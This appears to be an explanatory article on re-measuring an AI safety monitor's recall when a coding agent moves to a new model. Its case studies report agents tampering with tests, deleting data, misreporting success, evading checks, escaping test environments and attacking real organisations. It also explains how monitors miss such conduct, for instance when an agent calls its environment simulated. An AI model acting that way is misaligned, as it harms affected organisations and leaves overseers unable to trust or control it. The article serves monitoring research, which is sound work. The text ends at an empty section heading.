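# Finding misbehaviour examples to re-measure a monitor's recall on a new AI model

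## What monitor recall measures and why a new model puts it in doubt

A monitor is a system that reads the record of an AI model's work and flags suspected misbehaviour. It is usually a language model too, with written instructions on what to look for. Companies run monitors over models that act with some independence, especially coding agents, because these edit files, run commands and push changes to shared code without a person watching each step. To decide how far to trust a monitor, people need to know its recall, the share of real misbehaviour that it flags. Developers estimate recall by running the monitor on a labelled set of examples, which people or automatic tests have marked as misbehaviour or harmless without relying on the monitor.

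Most of the misbehaviour examples used to measure a monitor's recall come from earlier models. When a developer switches to a new model, the monitor still scores about the same on these examples, because neither it nor they have changed. But the new model's misbehaviour may be very different.

### What a monitor over a coding agent sees

When a software company lets a coding agent work on its code, each session leaves a transcript of the user's messages, the agent's messages, its reasoning where the company can see it, and every tool call (such as a command the agent ran or a file it edited) with its result. Some monitors read all of this. Others, such as the "action-only" monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), read only the parts an outside observer could see, which are the user messages, tool calls and outputs. Without the reasoning, a monitor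 sometimes can't tell an agent that drops a database table by mistake from one that drops it to hide an error, because both may issue the same command.

A positive is a transcript that contains the misbehaviour the monitor should flag. In this example, the agent misbehaves if it tampers with tests so that broken code passes, deletes data without permission, or reports success on work it never checked. Everything else, including ordinary bugs, counts as harmless here.

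The monitor gives each transcript a score, perhaps from 0 to 100, and flags those above a threshold that the company picks. Setting the flags against the true labels yields four counts: flagged positives (true positives, TP), positives the monitor passed over (false negatives, FN), harmless transcripts it flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless transcripts it left alone (true negatives, TN). The standard measures follow from them:

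- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

A monitor that flags 89 of 100 positives has a recall of 0.89 and a miss rate of 0.11. If it also flags 100 of 10,000 harmless transcripts, its false positive rate is 1%.

Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but can't reduce either. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. A similar trade-off appears across monitors. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, ran 22 language models as monitors over 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour, and found that models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation was moderate (−0.54) because some models were worse than others on both measures.

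How low a company can set the threshold depends on how rare failures are. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a failure, and the monitor has a recall of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 1%. Over 100,000 sessions, it will flag about 9 of the 10 failures, along with about 1,000 harmless sessions that reviewers have to read and dismiss. If they can review only 200 flags, the company has to raise the threshold and accept lower recall.

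Real failure rates vary widely with the behaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used a language-model judge to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, it found severe cases of "monitor evasion" (weakening a review or check without the user's permission) in 1.9% of sessions, and severe cases of overselling finished work in 1.8%. Both rates are about two hundred times the one in 10,000 assumed above. They rest on the judge's own verdicts, and the true rates could well be higher because the judge called a case severe only where the transcript alone could prove it.

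### Recall belongs to a monitor and a population of failures together

The monitor's recall of 0.89 depends on which examples of misbehaviour were used to measure it, though it is easily mistaken for a fact about the monitor alone. Medicine has long experience with the same mistake. Doctors call the recall of a diagnostic test its sensitivity, usually defined as "the proportion of people with the disease who test positive". *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that this definition doesn't specify which people with the disease are meant. They could be the patients in one study, in one country or anywhere.

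The choice of positive examples can change measured recall a lot. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) compared how well microscopy detected the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach biopsies from Portugal and Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists examined both sets, and a DNA test served as the reference. Microscopy found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese sample (96.2%) and 63 of 95 in the Mozambican one (66.3%). The likely reason is that the Mozambican infections were lighter. Among patients positive on both tests, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had only mild colonisation, against 5.0% of the Portuguese.

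Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off, so its sensitivity is lower where a larger share of the sick are borderline cases. Their example is a pregnancy test, which performs better at an antenatal clinic, where most pregnancies are well established, than in the wider community, where some have only just begun. The way researchers recruit patients can also affect the sensitivity they measure. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* notes that studies often enrol people who come to a clinic with symptoms, and that symptoms tend to accompany the bacterial load that the tests detect, so sensitivity might drop substantially in community screening. A labelled set of agent misbehaviour has a similar weakness, because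 many of its examples were included after somebody noticed them, and a failure that a person notices is probably easier for a monitor to catch too.

For a monitor, a simple formula captures the dependence. Sort all positives into failure classes, groups of one kind such as tampering with tests, so that each positive falls into exactly one class. Let *w*ₖ be the share of all positives that belong to class *k*, and *r*ₖ the monitor's recall within that class. Then

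overall recall = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ, where the shares add up to 1.

The *r* terms describe how well the monitor does on each kind of failure. The *w* terms depend on the agent and the work people give it, not on the monitor.

Each class's share of the failures matters because a monitor's recall can be very high on one class and very low on another. Yang and colleagues took a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and fine-tuned it as a monitor on safety and permission violations in code. Its miss rate on held-out examples of that class fell from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate rose to 86% on specification gaming in code, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work is assessed. Even when trained on every category at once, the monitor missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% for the untuned model. The experiment changed the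 monitor and held the failures fixed, so it is not evidence about what happens when the monitored model changes.

### Mix, appearance and new classes

A new model can change a monitor's overall recall in three ways, even if the monitor stays the same. The table shows each in turn for the software company, using invented figures. Each cell gives a class's share of failures and the monitor's recall on that class.

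| Situation | Tampering with tests | Deleting data | False reports of success | Unseen class | Overall recall | Missed per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% × 0.95 | 25% × 0.80 | 5% × 0.50 | none | 0.89 | 110 |
| New model, different mix | 30% × 0.95 | 40% × 0.80 | 30% × 0.50 | none | 0.755 | 245 |
| Tampering also looks different | 30% × 0.70 | 40% × 0.80 | 30% × 0.50 | none | 0.68 | 320 |
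| A new class appears as well | 24% × 0.70 | 32% × 0.80 | 24% × 0.50 | 20% × 0.10 | 0.564 | 436 |

A change of mix alone lowers recall from 0.89 to 0.755. The monitor catches the same share of each class as before, but the new agent tampers with tests less often and makes more false reports, which the monitor is worst at catching. The mix depends on users as well as on the model. In the Transluce data, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. The mix could therefore shift when a company moves its agent to a different team, even if the model stays the same.

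Recall can fall within a class when the misbehaviour changes appearance. For example, the old agent might have deleted the failing line from a test file, while the new one changes a configuration setting early in a long session so that the test never runs. Both count as tampering, but the evidence is now smaller and further from the point where the tests pass. If recall on tampering falls from 0.95 to 0.70, overall recall drops to 0.68. Longer sessions alone could have this effect, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that a useful evaluation should match real deployment in both the distribution and the length of sessions.

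A new model may also fail in ways that nobody had collected examples of. In the table's last row, these failures make up a fifth of the total, the other classes shrink in proportion, and the monitor flags one in ten of the new failures. Recall is then 0.564, so the monitor misses nearly 44% of failures, up from 11% originally. New kinds of failure have appeared in practice. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks, saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and paused access while it built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sessions. After incidents in which models got out of test environments, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier for aggressive probing of the test environment or escape from it. Neither company's account gives an older monitor's recall on the new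 failures, so the 10% in the table is a guess.

None of these changes has to lower recall. A clumsier model with blatant failures would raise it. Recall also stays the same if the new model fails more or less often but in the same ways and the same proportions, since twice as many failures then means twice as many misses and the same miss rate. Statisticians call this prior probability shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as a change in how frequent each label is while the examples under each label look the same. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that sensitivity varies with how common a disease is, but in their simulations this happens because a change in prevalence also changes the proportion of sick people who are borderline cases.

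The three changes call for different amounts of work. If only the mix of classes has changed and the new shares are known, the old class recalls still hold and the formula gives a total recall of 0.755. If the failures in a class look different, new examples of that class are needed. A new class must first be discovered, and until then the formula can only give limits for the total recall. With a fifth of failures in an unknown class and a recall of 0.68 on the rest, the total could be anywhere from 0.544, if the monitor misses the whole class, to 0.744, if it misses none of it.

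Statistical corrections that reuse the old labels do not solve this problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) studies methods for estimating how common a class is in new data. It treats concept shift, a change in what belongs to the class, as the hardest case and reports no known method designed to counter it. New kinds of misbehaviour often involve concept shift, because a command that earlier labellers had no reason to mark now counts as a violation.

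### Why reading random sessions is not enough

The most direct remedy would be to draw the new model's transcripts at random, have people read them, and count how many of the failures the monitor flagged. Because random sampling doesn't favour any kind of failure, the estimate would reflect the new model's actual mix of failures, including new classes, and how they appear in its transcripts. But if one transcript in 10,000 contains a failure, a team would need to read about 500,000 to find 50 failures. At five minutes each, that is some 42,000 hours, or roughly twenty years of full-time work for one person.

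Fifty positives also give only a rough estimate of recall. Each one moves the estimate by two percentage points, and a class that makes up 5% of positives would contribute only two or three examples. To collect 50 examples of that class alone, someone would have to read about 10 million transcripts.

Random reading is much more practical for frequent misbehaviour. At the 1.9% rate that Transluce found for severe monitor evasion, a small team could find 50 cases by reading around 2,600 sessions. But companies often want a monitor most for rare, serious failures, and random reading would find too few of those to measure recall.

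Reading only the sessions that the monitor flagged takes far less work, and many teams have to do it anyway to deal with the alarms, but it cannot measure recall. Every failure found this way is one the monitor caught, so the measured recall would be 100% no matter how many failures it missed.

### Four sources of new positives

Developers therefore have to look for positives where they are more common than in ordinary traffic, or make them. There are four main ways to do it:

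- Incident mining means searching real logs, user reports and investigations for failures that happened unprompted, as Anthropic did when it ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations to look for escapes.
- In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately try to produce misbehaviour, sometimes misbehaviour of a sort that the monitor will miss.
- A model organism is a model that researchers have trained or prompted to be misaligned in a known way, so that they can study what it does.
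- Synthetic transcripts are records of misbehaviour that a model wrote or that someone made by editing a real session; *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* introduces two automated methods for producing them in quantity.

All four introduce selection bias because each favours some kinds of examples over others. Examples found in one way can also help produce others. For example, OpenAI used failures it had observed in internal use to design adversarial evaluations.

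Separately from this list, transcripts can be classed as on-policy or off-policy. In an on-policy transcript, the model generated all of its own output in the context shown, and nobody altered anything afterwards. An off-policy transcript has been written, edited or stripped of its original instructions by somebody, so no model ever acted this way in the context shown. Suppose a researcher tells the coding agent to tamper with a test and records the session. The transcript is on-policy if the instruction is left in, though it shows an agent doing as it was told. If the researcher deletes the instruction so that the tampering looks like the agent's own idea, the transcript becomes off-policy, even though the agent produced every word and command.

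Incident mining yields on-policy transcripts if nobody edits the logs. Red-teaming usually does too, if the provocation stays in the record. A specially trained model organism also acts on-policy, but it is not the model the company deploys. Synthetic transcripts are off-policy by definition.

The distinction matters because editing can bias measured recall. An agent told to tamper may mention that instruction in its reasoning, or explain its plan more openly than an agent acting unprompted. If a monitor flags the transcript for that reason, its measured recall will be too high. Editing can also remove cues that a real failure would contain, which may make measured recall too low. On-policy transcripts avoid both problems, but they can still be unrepresentative of deployment, because a model can act unprompted in a test scenario that no customer would create.

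## Checking what the old labelled set can still show

A company that switches its coding agent to a new model usually still has the labelled set of failures it used for the old one. People spent time finding and labelling those failures, and some may well recur, so it makes sense to check how each example can still be used. The company can relabel the examples under a written definition of misbehaviour, then put the new model in the situation that preceded each old failure and see what it does.

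### Writing down what counts as a positive

The labels in an inherited set may follow rules that nobody wrote down, or that changed as the set grew. The company has to decide how much of a session each label covers. Suppose an agent disables four tests in one session and then reports that everything passes, and the monitor flags only the report. If the label applies to the whole transcript, there is one positive and the monitor caught it. If it applies to each action, there are five positives and the monitor caught one, so its recall is 0.2. A monitor that can block a command before it runs needs labels on single actions, one that runs after each exchange (a user's message and everything the agent does in response) needs a label per exchange, and one that sends finished sessions to a reviewer needs only a label per transcript.

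Whole-transcript labels work less well for long sessions, where a monitor can flag something harmless near the start and get credit for catching a failure that happens hours later. To prevent this, labellers can mark the step where the failure happens and count a flag only if the monitor's explanation points to that step. Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that requires the monitor to quote its evidence, which makes this check possible. But the prompt also changes what monitors flag. With it, they missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised far more false alarms in that category.

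It is harder to decide whether the label should describe what the agent did or what it meant to do. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that intent isn't really a property of a transcript, because it depends on which agent produced the transcript. One agent might fail a test of dangerous capabilities because it can't do the task, while another fails on purpose and leaves the same record. If the agent states a motive in its visible reasoning, the case may be clear. Without that reasoning, a labeller has the same difficulty as a monitor that sees only the agent's actions.

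When the AISI researchers read transcripts their own monitor had flagged, they found more than half ambiguous. The monitor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 3,000 transcripts of coding tasks, honest agent runs and public chatbot conversations, with the threshold set to flag roughly 1%. Of 25 flagged transcripts, the researchers judged 6 to be intentional misbehaviour, 5 false alarms and 14 ambiguous. Most of the ambiguous ones were users' attempts to get round a chatbot's restrictions, code with both harmless and harmful uses, or made-up answers to coding tasks. The monitor was right about 24% of the flagged transcripts if none of the ambiguous ones count as misbehaviour, and 80% if they all do. The sample is small, and a monitor that looked for outcomes instead of intent would probably have left fewer cases in doubt.

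So the written rule should, where possible, name something a reader can check. For example, "the agent concealed a failure" could become "the agent reported a test as passing when its last run had failed", and "the agent destroyed data" could become "the agent deleted files outside the folder the user named, without asking". Rules like these also cover honest mistakes, so the company has to decide whether the monitor should flag those.

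For some kinds of misbehaviour, an experiment can replace some of the guesswork. To collect examples of sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with somebody, Yang and colleagues kept only cases where the model answered correctly without a misleading hint and switched to the wrong answer when they added one. For specification gaming, many failures are hard to tell from incompetence, so they had two experts review each candidate and kept those that both called gaming. The AISI researchers suggest a stricter review by ten experts who must all agree.

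Requiring unanimity gives clean labels, but it also removes the borderline cases, which are probably the ones a monitor misses most often. It is safer to keep these cases under a separate label and calculate recall with and without them. For example, an inherited set of 200 supposed positives might hold 120 clear ones, 60 ambiguous ones and 20 that are harmless under the written rule. If the monitor flags 108 of the clear positives and 24 of the ambiguous ones, its recall is 0.90 on the clear cases and 0.73 on both groups together. The gap comes entirely from whether ambiguous cases count as positives, and a reader who sees only one figure won't know it exists.

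Whoever relabels the set should not see the monitor's scores. If the monitor flagged 80 of 100 positives, a labeller who knows which 20 it missed may look harder at those and decide that half were never misbehaviour. Measured recall then rises from 0.80 to 0.89 although the monitor is no better. Two people can independently label the same sample to check how often they agree when applying the labelling rule, and their disagreements show which parts of the rule need rewriting.

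A language model can do much of the labelling if people check a sample of its work. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) used one to mark unsupported statements in other models' answers, then checked 90 of the answers and their 220 marked passages by hand. The labeller rarely overlooked a clearly unsupported statement, but it often marked statements that the source plainly supported. In a set of agent failures, these errors would make a monitor's recall look lower than it is, because each harmless example labelled as a failure counts as a miss when the monitor correctly ignores it. The labelling model should also differ from the monitor's model, since two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same failures.

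### Replaying old failures with the new model

Once the labels are reliable, the company can test whether the new model still fails in the old situations. The procedure for each old positive is:

1. Find the step where the failure begins and cut the transcript just before it.
2. Restore the files and tools to their state at that point, so that new commands return real results.
3. Let the new model continue several times, with the same settings as in deployment.
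4. Label each continuation under the written rule, again without the monitor's scores, as the same failure, another failure or no failure.
5. Run the monitor on the continuations that contain a failure.

OpenAI uses a similar method on ordinary traffic. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, researchers take recent conversations, replace the older model's reply with one from the model they plan to release, and search the results for new kinds of failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they tested this on four GPT-5 series models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see real usage data. Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* treats sessions with heavy tool use as a separate challenge.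 The new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and the log would then have no result to return. Step 2 therefore needs a working copy of the environment.

Each result of a replay has a different meaning for the old example:

| New model's continuations | What this suggests | What to do with the old example |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure at least once | The new model can still fail this way from this starting point | Keep it, and compare the monitor's scores on the old and new versions |
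| Another failure | The situation still leads to misbehaviour, but the old label doesn't describe it | Keep it, and label the new failure separately, in a new class if no existing one fits |
| No failure | The new model may no longer fail here, may fail too rarely to show it in a few tries, or may be reacting to text it didn't write | Keep it, but don't conclude that the class has disappeared |

When the same failure recurs, the company gets a pair of transcripts with the same task and the same kind of misbehaviour from two different models. If the monitor flags 95 of 100 old transcripts but only 70 of their new counterparts, the failure probably looks different in the new model, and recall within that class has dropped. The real drop could be larger, because the two transcripts in each pair are identical up to the cut, which makes them more alike than transcripts of two separate sessions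 would be. A replayed failure is also off-policy, because the new model wrote only the part after the cut.

A few clean continuations rule out only high failure rates. If the new model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten tries, this chance reaches 95% only if *p* is at least about 26%. A hundred tries give the same chance of catching a failure rate of about 3%, and about 300 tries a rate of 1%. OpenAI regenerated the last reply in roughly 100,000 public chatbot conversations, and reports that a failure would need a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that test.

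These figures apply to one starting point at a time. Continuations from the same cut tend to go the same way, so ten continuations from each of 50 old positives don't count as 500 independent tests of a failure class. If the company can do only 500 runs and wants to know whether a class still occurs at all, it learns more from many starting points with a few continuations each.

### Why a clean replay doesn't show that the failure is gone

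In a replay, the new model receives another model's messages as if it had written them itself. Researchers call this inserted text a prefill. A model that treats the prefill as text it didn't write, or that tends not to continue in the same direction, may behave better than it would in a session of its own.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the replay test. They took 500 synthetic transcripts of agents doing things like copying model weights without permission or sabotaging research. They cut each transcript just before a late message that contained misbehaviour and had the tested model write one new message from there. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the new message continued the misbehaviour.

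Recent models mostly did not continue the misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 avoided it in about 94% of the 500 transcripts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.2 continued it in about 30 transcripts and Claude 3 Haiku in about 210. Release date predicted the result better than size did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is larger but slightly older than Haiku 4.5, avoided further misbehaviour in only about 76% of transcripts. If the trend has continued, newer models will avoid it even more often, and a company that replays old failures with one of them should expect many clean continuations regardless of how the model behaves in deployment.

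Wang and colleagues list four possible reasons for the improvement. Newer models may be more inclined to return to good behaviour, which is what the test is supposed to measure. They may be better at recognising that the earlier actions were wrong. They may notice that they did not write the earlier messages and so disregard them, or notice that the scenario is a test. Either of the last two would make the new model look safer in a replay than it is in real work.

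To see whether models notice the inserted text, Wang and colleagues asked each one, after its continuation, whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. This doesn't establish that it recognised the text as inserted, because nobody had a collection of similar misbehaviour that Opus 4.5 really had committed to use as a control. It is therefore unknown how often the model would have disowned its own misbehaviour too. In another of their experiments, on ordinary coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

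Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text that argued for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never disowned text it had written itself. It returned to its usual choice more often than it recognised the insertion, for example in 48.6% of cases when the inserted text was reasoning.

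A model can revert even when it can barely tell that text has been tampered with. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected the inserted reasoning in 86.8% of cases, but its accuracy at telling tampered text from its own was 52.7%, when guessing would give 50%. It usually treated the text as a leading question or as its own mistake. So many of the refusals in replays could reflect a real reluctance to misbehave. Even then, the replay would show only that the new model doesn't continue another model's misbehaviour, while the company wants to know whether it starts any itself.

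Cutting before the first sign of misbehaviour, as in the procedure above, should reduce this problem because the new model then sees only ordinary work. Wang and colleagues cut much later, so their refusal rates are probably higher than a company would get with an early cut. A late cut can also lead a model to misbehave in situations it might never have got into by itself. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself elsewhere once it believed it had started one.

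The software that stores and reloads transcripts can also reveal to the model that it is reading a replay. In one experiment, a widely used evaluation tool added tags to another model's messages when it reloaded them. The tags were hidden in the tool's transcript viewer, but Claude Opus 4.5 could see them and cited them as proof that it hadn't written the messages. On one set of chat transcripts, it said the messages weren't its own 34% of the time with the tags and 10% without them. A company should therefore read the raw text the model receives before trusting any replay.

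Writing style also affects whether a model recognises inserted text. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write the insertions, with five of its own earlier answers as a guide, its recognition of inserted reasoning fell from 34% to 6%. Rewriting old sessions in the new model's style might make replays less conspicuous, but it would also move them even further from what really happened. A simpler check is to give the new model the original task from the beginning, with nothing inserted. Any failure would then be the new model's own, though it may never reach the situation in which the old model failed.

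### Labels belong to the model that produced the behaviour

Some labelled sets store the task or prompt that led to a failure and mark it as a positive, but don't record what the model did. These labels can't carry over to a new model. A jailbreak experiment by Bar-Shalom and colleagues shows how badly they would fit. The researchers added the same 119-character string, which others had developed to make models comply, to each of 3,000 harmful requests. They gave the identical prompts to six open models, and an automatic grader judged whether each answer really helped with the request.

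The attack worked on 7.8% of requests for Llama-2-13B, 8.5% for Llama-2-7B, 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 25.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, 44.2% for Mistral-7B and 51.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Llama-2-7B was among the most resistant even though it was one of the models used to optimise the attack.

If someone had labelled the prompts by whether Mistral-Nemo complied and reused the labels for Llama-2-13B, 1,548 prompts would be labelled positive. Llama-2-13B complied with only 234 requests in total, so at least 1,314 of those labels (85%) would be wrong. A monitor that correctly did not flag the mislabelled sessions would appear to miss most of the misbehaviour.

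The six models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the test used single requests for harmful text, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current coding agent. Relabelling is necessary regardless of those percentages, because whether a prompt leads to misbehaviour depends on both the prompt and the model. Someone has to run the new model and label what it does. A complete transcript of the old model misbehaving, however, remains a true positive, although the new model may never do anything similar.

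### Whether detectors transfer to a new model

A monitor could still work well on a new model if the signs of misbehaviour stay the same. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this for detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. They trained each detector on five of the six models and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

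An ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations, was close to useless on an unseen model, averaging 51.4 for made-up statements and 47.2 for jailbreaks. LEMON, a detector designed to transfer, averaged 68 to 69 for made-up statements and 63 to 65 for jailbreaks, depending on the version. LEMON is clearly better than chance, but it would still rank many harmless examples above real failures.

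The probe may have failed because models can represent similar information in different internal locations, so a classifier trained to read one location finds nothing there in the next model. The strength of one attention-based sign of made-up statements had almost no correlation (0.04) between matching locations in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. A company that relies on probes should expect to retrain them for every new model. A monitor that reads transcripts doesn't have this problem, since a deleted test looks the same whichever model deleted it, but the LEMON results don't show how well such monitors transfer.

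Text-reading monitors may have a different weakness if a developer trained or tuned them on old or edited examples. They might learn to look for traces of editing, or for the old model's phrasing, and do worse when these are missing. Edited text does seem to contain such traces. In a further experiment by Wang and colleagues, which replaced individual replies in existing conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell the original replies from the substitutes, with an AUC of 80 on the same scale. The experiment didn't test monitors, so the effect on their performance is not established. The company can check for it by comparing the monitor's scores on old positives with its scores on failures that the new model produced unaided.

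### Keeping the old positives as a regression test

Old positives are well suited to regression testing, which in software means checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The company keeps the set unchanged, records which examples the monitor flags, and reruns the whole set whenever it edits the monitor's instructions, replaces the model behind it or moves the threshold. Rerunning it gives no new information if only the monitored agent has changed.

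The company should compare results example by example. Suppose the monitor flagged 178 of 200 old positives and flags 176 after a change to its instructions. The net loss of two could consist of 12 positives that the monitor no longer catches and 10 that it newly catches. If 9 of the 12 involve deleted data, the change has made the monitor much worse at catching that class. The company also has to rerun the harmless examples to see whether the false positive rate has risen.

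A regression test is also useful when the new agent's logs have a different format. If the old transcripts include the agent's full reasoning and the new ones include only a summary or none at all, the company can remove the reasoning from the old positives and score them again. If the number caught fell from 178 to 130, that would show how much the monitor relied on the missing reasoning. The company can run this test before the new agent has run, because the result doesn't depend on how the new model fails.

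The company should keep old positives in this test even if the new model never repeated the failure in replays, because a clean replay is weak evidence that the model won't fail that way, and storing an example takes almost no resources. It should report the result as "the monitor flags 178 of the 200 inherited positives", and include the old model's name and the labelling rule. Calling it "89% recall" would encourage readers to apply the figure to the new model, whose failures the set doesn't contain.

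## Finding real failures of the new model in logs and incident reports

After a new coding agent has worked for a few weeks, its logs probably contain some real failures that nobody provoked. The monitor's alarms can't reveal the failures it missed, so searching the logs and incident reports requires methods that don't depend on the monitor.

### Why a monitor's own finds can't test it

A company with a working monitor already has some confirmed failures in the flags that reviewers upheld. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three from the company's internal use of its coding agent. Auto mode is a monitor that checks proposed tool calls and blocks dangerous ones before they run. It stopped the agent from posting an internal report on a public site, from deleting running training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and from taking full control of a cloud account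 when the task needed only read access to billing. These cases show how a recent model fails, but using them to test auto mode would give a recall of three out of three, because they include only failures it caught.

The error is harder to spot when only part of a labelled set comes from the monitor. Suppose a set has 100 positives. Seventy are there only because the monitor flagged them. Users reported the other 30, and the monitor also flagged 15 of those. Recall on the whole set is 85%, but the monitor could not have missed any of the first 70. Its recall on the 30 that users reported is 50%.

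A team can also make the opposite mistake and file the 15 shared failures only under "found by the monitor". That leaves 15 user reports, none of which the monitor flagged, which makes its recall on user reports look like zero. So each example needs a record of every channel that found it, and recall on user-reported failures has to include those the monitor also flagged.

Some examples depend on the monitor indirectly. An earlier version of the monitor may have found an example, or a reviewer may have read a session closely because the monitor raised an alarm in the user's previous one. The current monitor will probably catch a larger share of such examples than of failures found in other ways.

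A search based on the monitor's flags could have missed a real failure at Anthropic. During cybersecurity tests, several Claude models attacked real organisations through an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic later ran three of the incidents through an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts instead of blocking actions. The monitor would have flagged the incidents involving Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model. It would probably have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because it flagged only about 1% of that model's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

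If Anthropic had looked for incidents only among this monitor's flags, it would have found two of the three and measured perfect recall. Three incidents are too few to estimate recall, but the search would have missed the one that worried Anthropic most. The monitor did catch the research model's incident, but according to Anthropic, it would probably have missed that one too if the model had not noticed the harm and described it.

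The other channels vary in how independent they are of the monitor. Users and security teams mostly react to different evidence from the monitor's. String searches cover the same transcripts but involve no judgement about them, while a second language model may share the monitor's blind spots. Reading randomly chosen transcripts is independent by design, but it finds few failures for the effort.

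### Users who deny or complain

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command, and a denial can point to attempted misbehaviour. But denials are a weak signal. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject only 3% of these requests. Some of the rejected commands are surely harmless, and users who approve everything out of habit leave no denials to search.

To find out how often people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Even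 so, if a company collects failures from the requests its users denied, the set will probably contain too few from late in long sessions.

People complain only after harm has happened, and only if they notice it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had reached two of the three affected organisations and that neither had detected the intrusion, so waiting for complaints would have produced no examples from either. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them.

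Incident reports from other companies can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has looked for, but they rarely include a transcript that a monitor could read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out the agent's reasoning and browsing history. Anthropic did publish the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other companies can run their monitors on it. However, it provides only one positive example, and developers may eventually train monitors on it.

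### The UK AISI investigation

Security teams can notice a failure without reading what the agent wrote, because they watch network traffic and account activity. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case from July 2026, when the institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. Each agent had to break in and find a piece of protected data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

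Over the following days, the institute reviewed all 122 runs with automated transcript scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

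Only the agent's use of Tor set off the alert, so an agent that misbehaved without using Tor might have gone unnoticed. The review found the rest of the misbehaviour, and because it covered every run, the institute could also count the runs that contained none. If the reviewers recognised every failure, anyone who tests a monitor on these 122 runs can calculate its recall on the whole set without estimating the total number of failures.

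The number of positives in the set is less clear. UK AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one long line of activity by a single agent and were not separate incidents. A monitor could therefore flag most of them while recognising only one kind of failure. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. Misbehaviour appeared in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with other models. This suggests a real difference between models on the same tasks, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the agents had not shared information.

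The conditions also limit what the examples can represent. The public can't use these models with the filters off, and the agents had instructions to attack something. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed which systems were in and out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. A company whose agent fixes billing software should categorize these failures separately rather than treat them as typical of its own traffic.

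### Searching for strings and running a second scanner

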